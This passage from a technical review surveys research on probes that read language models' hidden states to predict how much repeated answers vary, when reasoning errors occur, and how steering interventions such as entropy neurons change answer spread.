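For each training question, the team generated one answer with greedy decoding and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at *T* = 1 and computed their semantic entropy, which can be done without knowing the correct answer.

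The team then labelled each question's entropy "high" or "low". They chose the cut-off that minimises the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, a cut-off between 0.3 and 1.5 gives a sum of 0.09, while one between 0 and 0.3 gives 1.26. The probe is a logistic regression that outputs the probability of a "high" label. Using two labels made these probes easier to compare with probes for correctness, but it discarded the differences within each group.

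A language model computes a hidden state for each token at each of its layers. Kossen and colleagues tested the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For short answers from four models, the hidden states at the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, which generally rose in later layers. The AUROC was only slightly lower at the end of the question, so much of the information is present before the model writes anything. For full-sentence answers, the middle layers more often did best, probably because the last layers mostly encode the next word.

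The team also used the probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. On the question sets used for training, the two kinds performed about equally well. On new question sets, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. Computing semantic entropy from ten samples still worked better than either kind of probe.

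Kossen and colleagues suggest that spread is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is, because spread is a property of the model while correctness depends on outside information. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn features of its training set, such as which subjects the model is good at, that don't help on other data.

A probe can achieve a high AUROC just by recognising the form of a question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B did very well even in the earliest layers. The team thinks this is probably because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy.

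To check for such shortcuts, the team gave the same model TriviaQA questions with a passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe does not rely only on the topic or form of the question. But the passage also made the questions easier, so a probe for difficulty or the chance of error would have reacted the same way.

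### Later probes for answer shares

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, predicted a graded measure of spread instead of one of two labels. Their target was the probability that two independent answers to a question agree, which is 1 minus the Brier variance. They predicted it from the hidden state at the last token of the question in four open models. On new questions, the rank correlation between prediction and target was 0.68 to 0.75 for school mathematics, where they estimated the target from repeated answers, and 0.38 to 0.68 for two multiple-choice sets, where they computed it from the model's option probabilities.

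In the same study, Yu and colleagues found that a probe trained on correctness labels can learn something other than correctness. They trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Probes trained on pairs where the model favoured the correct answer chose correct answers on new questions more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability. Probes trained on pairs where the model favoured the wrong answer did worse than the baseline in all 12 combinations of model and question set, although these pairs were also labelled correctly.

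Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model favoured. They still chose the correct answer on 70% to 83% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. A probe intended to detect correctness may therefore measure each answer's share instead. It would then fail on questions like number 2 in the table, where the most common answer is wrong.

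*Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a probe to predict the share of an answer class, with the aim of speeding up text generation. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains a probe on the high and low entropy labels for an agent that searches the web, and notes that the hidden states may also reflect gaps or conflicts in the search results.

Hidden states can predict the spread of a model's repeated answers, but that success doesn't carry over to variance in the classical sense, which comes from retraining. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict how much of a model's next-token loss was avoidable. For the largest models in four families, the spread across an ensemble explained 27% to 54% of the variation in avoidable loss. A linear probe on one model's hidden states explained 10% in one family, and in the other three its predictions were worse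 than always guessing the average.

### Errors in long reasoning

Probes for reasoning usually predict whether a single run fails. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on greedy solutions to 100 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state from the first reasoning step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. The model's self-reported confidence, on a five-point scale, averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

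The first-step result comes from 89 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The hidden state also depends on the problem, which the word classifier was not given, so part of the gap may come from information about how hard the problem is.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores in three of four models, but the difference was small in the fourth, and only 13 to 24 problems per model had both correct and wrong solutions. A model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant difference. Where wrong solutions do score higher than correct ones to the same problem, the probe's score must depend on something about the individual run, because all four quantities in the table are the same for every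 run of a question.

The team then tried to use the signal to prevent errors:

- Shifting the hidden states away from the "error" direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, while a majority vote gave 75%.
- Asking the model to retry when the probe flagged an error brought no gain.
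- Blending in hidden states from a correct solution in equal parts reduced accuracy from 65% to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments show that the signal is not a practical way to correct errors, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because a blend that destroys the output altogether is too crude to test a specific mechanism. The team also judged every intervention by accuracy, which doesn't show whether repeated answers became more or less varied.

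*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separated three kinds of failure by restarting Qwen3 several times from points along each failed solution. In a capability gap, the model almost never reaches the correct answer, even from the beginning. In a near miss, the model can still reach the correct answer from every point tested. In the third kind, one step puts the correct answer out of reach.

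A probe trained on final correctness missed many of these failures, giving them at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 47% of the near misses and 81% of the failures caused by one step. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained on success rates after restarts, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, the result shows that a probe's ranking of failures can depend on its training.

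Finding the decisive step was harder. In the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions, that step came at a median of 70% of the way through. A rule that always predicts the same fraction of the solution's length did at least as well as the trained probe in all ten runs. An average of several probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain information beyond the step's typical position. The labels rest on only a few restarts per step, which may obscure that information.

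### Variation that arises after the hidden state

Subhnil and colleagues also prove a limit on what any probe can read during a run. Let *s* be the text so far, and let *V*\* be the highest chance of success at the current step or any later step of that run. A function of *s* can recover *V*\* exactly only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(V^*\mid s)=0.$$

*V*\* depends on tokens not yet sampled. If different samples would lead to different values, the current hidden state cannot encode which one will occur. The team did not measure the variance of *V*\* across samples, and they state that this limit does not explain their results on finding the decisive step.

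The limit applies to predicting the outcome of a single run. The model, the prompt and the decoding settings fix the answer distribution before the first draw, so the proof doesn't rule out a hidden state that encodes the spread. AUROC on single runs can therefore understate how well a probe predicts the chance of failure. Suppose half of the questions have a 20% chance of failure and half have an 80% chance. A probe that predicts these chances exactly has an AUROC of only 0.80 for single runs. If every question had a 50% chance of failure, such a probe would score 0.5.

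An early phrase in a model's output can change how likely each outcome is. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report that a model complied with one request 70% of the time when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", and 40% of the time when it began with "Alright, so I need to". If the two openings were equally likely, the choice between them would account for 9% of the variance in the outcome, by the law of total variance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens in GPT-3.5's answers that abruptly changed which final answer was likely.

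The odds of each outcome can change as a model generates text, and its later hidden states can reflect the new odds. Kortukov and colleagues restarted four reasoning models after each sentence and trained probes to predict the chance of behaviours such as refusing a request. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were much worse at predicting it in advance.

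Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether such predictions need the model's own hidden states or only its text. They predicted the full distribution of Llama 3.2 3B's final answers at each token of its reasoning. The average KL divergence was 0.11 with Llama's hidden states and 0.19 with those of Gemma 2 2B run on the same text. Most of the information is therefore in the text, but Llama's own states seem to add some. The test used ten questions and held out token positions rather than whole questions, so it doesn't show that the predictor would work on a new question.

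### From prediction to explanation

An explanation of variable errors would identify something inside the model that changes when the spread changes, and that changes the spread when researchers alter it. The hidden state at the end of the prompt does not meet the first condition when temperature varies, because the software applies temperature after the model computes its logits. A probe at that position therefore predicts the same spread at every temperature, even though the actual spread changes.

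Temperature can also reverse which of two questions has the higher entropy, so no single score could rank such questions correctly at every temperature. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models gave more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at *T* = 0.5 than at *T* = 1. A better probe would take the temperature as an input or predict the share of each answer. For one-token answers, the softmax formula can then convert those shares into the spread at any temperature. Kossen and colleagues took all their labels at *T* = 1, so their results don't test the effect of temperature.

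Paraphrasing the questions is a stricter test than adding passages. A researcher could sample several answers to each paraphrase of a question, then check whether the probe's prediction tracks the spread of those answers from one paraphrase to the next. Each paraphrase would require the same facts, so a probe that only detected the question's subject would fail.

Comparing runs on the same question can control for difficulty when predicting single errors, but not when predicting spread, because those runs all share one spread. One can instead compare questions with the same error rate and different spreads, like questions 2 and 3 in the table, or adjust for a difficulty score from other models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) fitted such a score to repeated runs of 32 models, treating each model's chance of solving a problem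 as a function of its ability minus the problem's difficulty.

The same study shows that answer length can be misleading. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly the hidden state moves from the start to the end of the reasoning, as the straight-line distance divided by the length of the path. After they removed the effect of answer length, harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Without that correction, harder problems seemed to have less direct paths.

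Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that the number of tokens alone was a competitive predictor of correctness. Their own measure, based on how much the hidden states change from token to token, still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length. They did not predict spread, but variance rose with reasoning length in the Hot Mess study, so a probe that only estimated how long a model would reason could appear to predict spread.

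### Interventions on spread

The most direct evidence would come from an intervention that changes the spread without changing the modal answer. Researchers have nearly done this for single tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) described "entropy neurons" in the model's last layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how these neurons work and found them in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

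Before a model converts its last hidden state into logits, it divides the state by a measure of the state's size. Entropy neurons add a large vector to the state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the state larger, so the division shrinks all the logits by about the same factor. Doubling the divisor halves the logits, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to *T* = 2 and leaves the most likely token unchanged.

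When Stolfo and colleagues fixed these neurons at their average activity, the entropy of the next-token distribution changed, but the most likely token mostly stayed the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a later test on GPT-2, in which disabling three of these neurons lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, changed the spread of an agent's whole decisions. The agent, based on the open model Mixtral-8x7B, repeatedly wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons that gave noisy rewards. It soon settled on one button, even when both gave the same average reward. Raising the temperature barely changed this behavior before the outputs became unusable.

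Rahn and colleagues estimated the entropy of a language model agent's choice at many decision points by sampling 25 responses at each. They then averaged the model's hidden states from just before each decision, giving more weight to decisions with high entropy. Adding the resulting vector to the model's hidden states made its choices much more varied, while adding a version with shuffled entries had no effect. A vector computed from a task about choosing buttons also worked when the prompt described slot machines, which is some evidence that the vector does not depend on the wording. But they report the entropy of the choices, which doesn't show whether the agent's preferred button stayed the same. The agent's written thoughts also shifted towards exploring, so the intervention may have changed its strategy as well as its consistency.

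Yu and colleagues built a steering vector intended to favour correct answers and added it to the hidden states of a Gemma 3 model. The vector favoured whichever answer had the higher probability beforehand, even when that answer was wrong. Such an effect would reduce the spread of answers without changing the most common answer. However, the team measured changes in the log-probabilities of given answers and did not sample new ones.

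*U-Space* (2026) steers models towards several kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity, and shows examples in which the text becomes less confident. Expressed doubt differs from answer spread, since a model could hedge the same way on every run.

When a model reasons before answering, an intervention on token entropy may change the modal answer, because it acts on every token of the reasoning, as temperature does. A full test would therefore sample complete answers with and without the intervention and check that, on each question, p_m changes but the modal answer stays the same.
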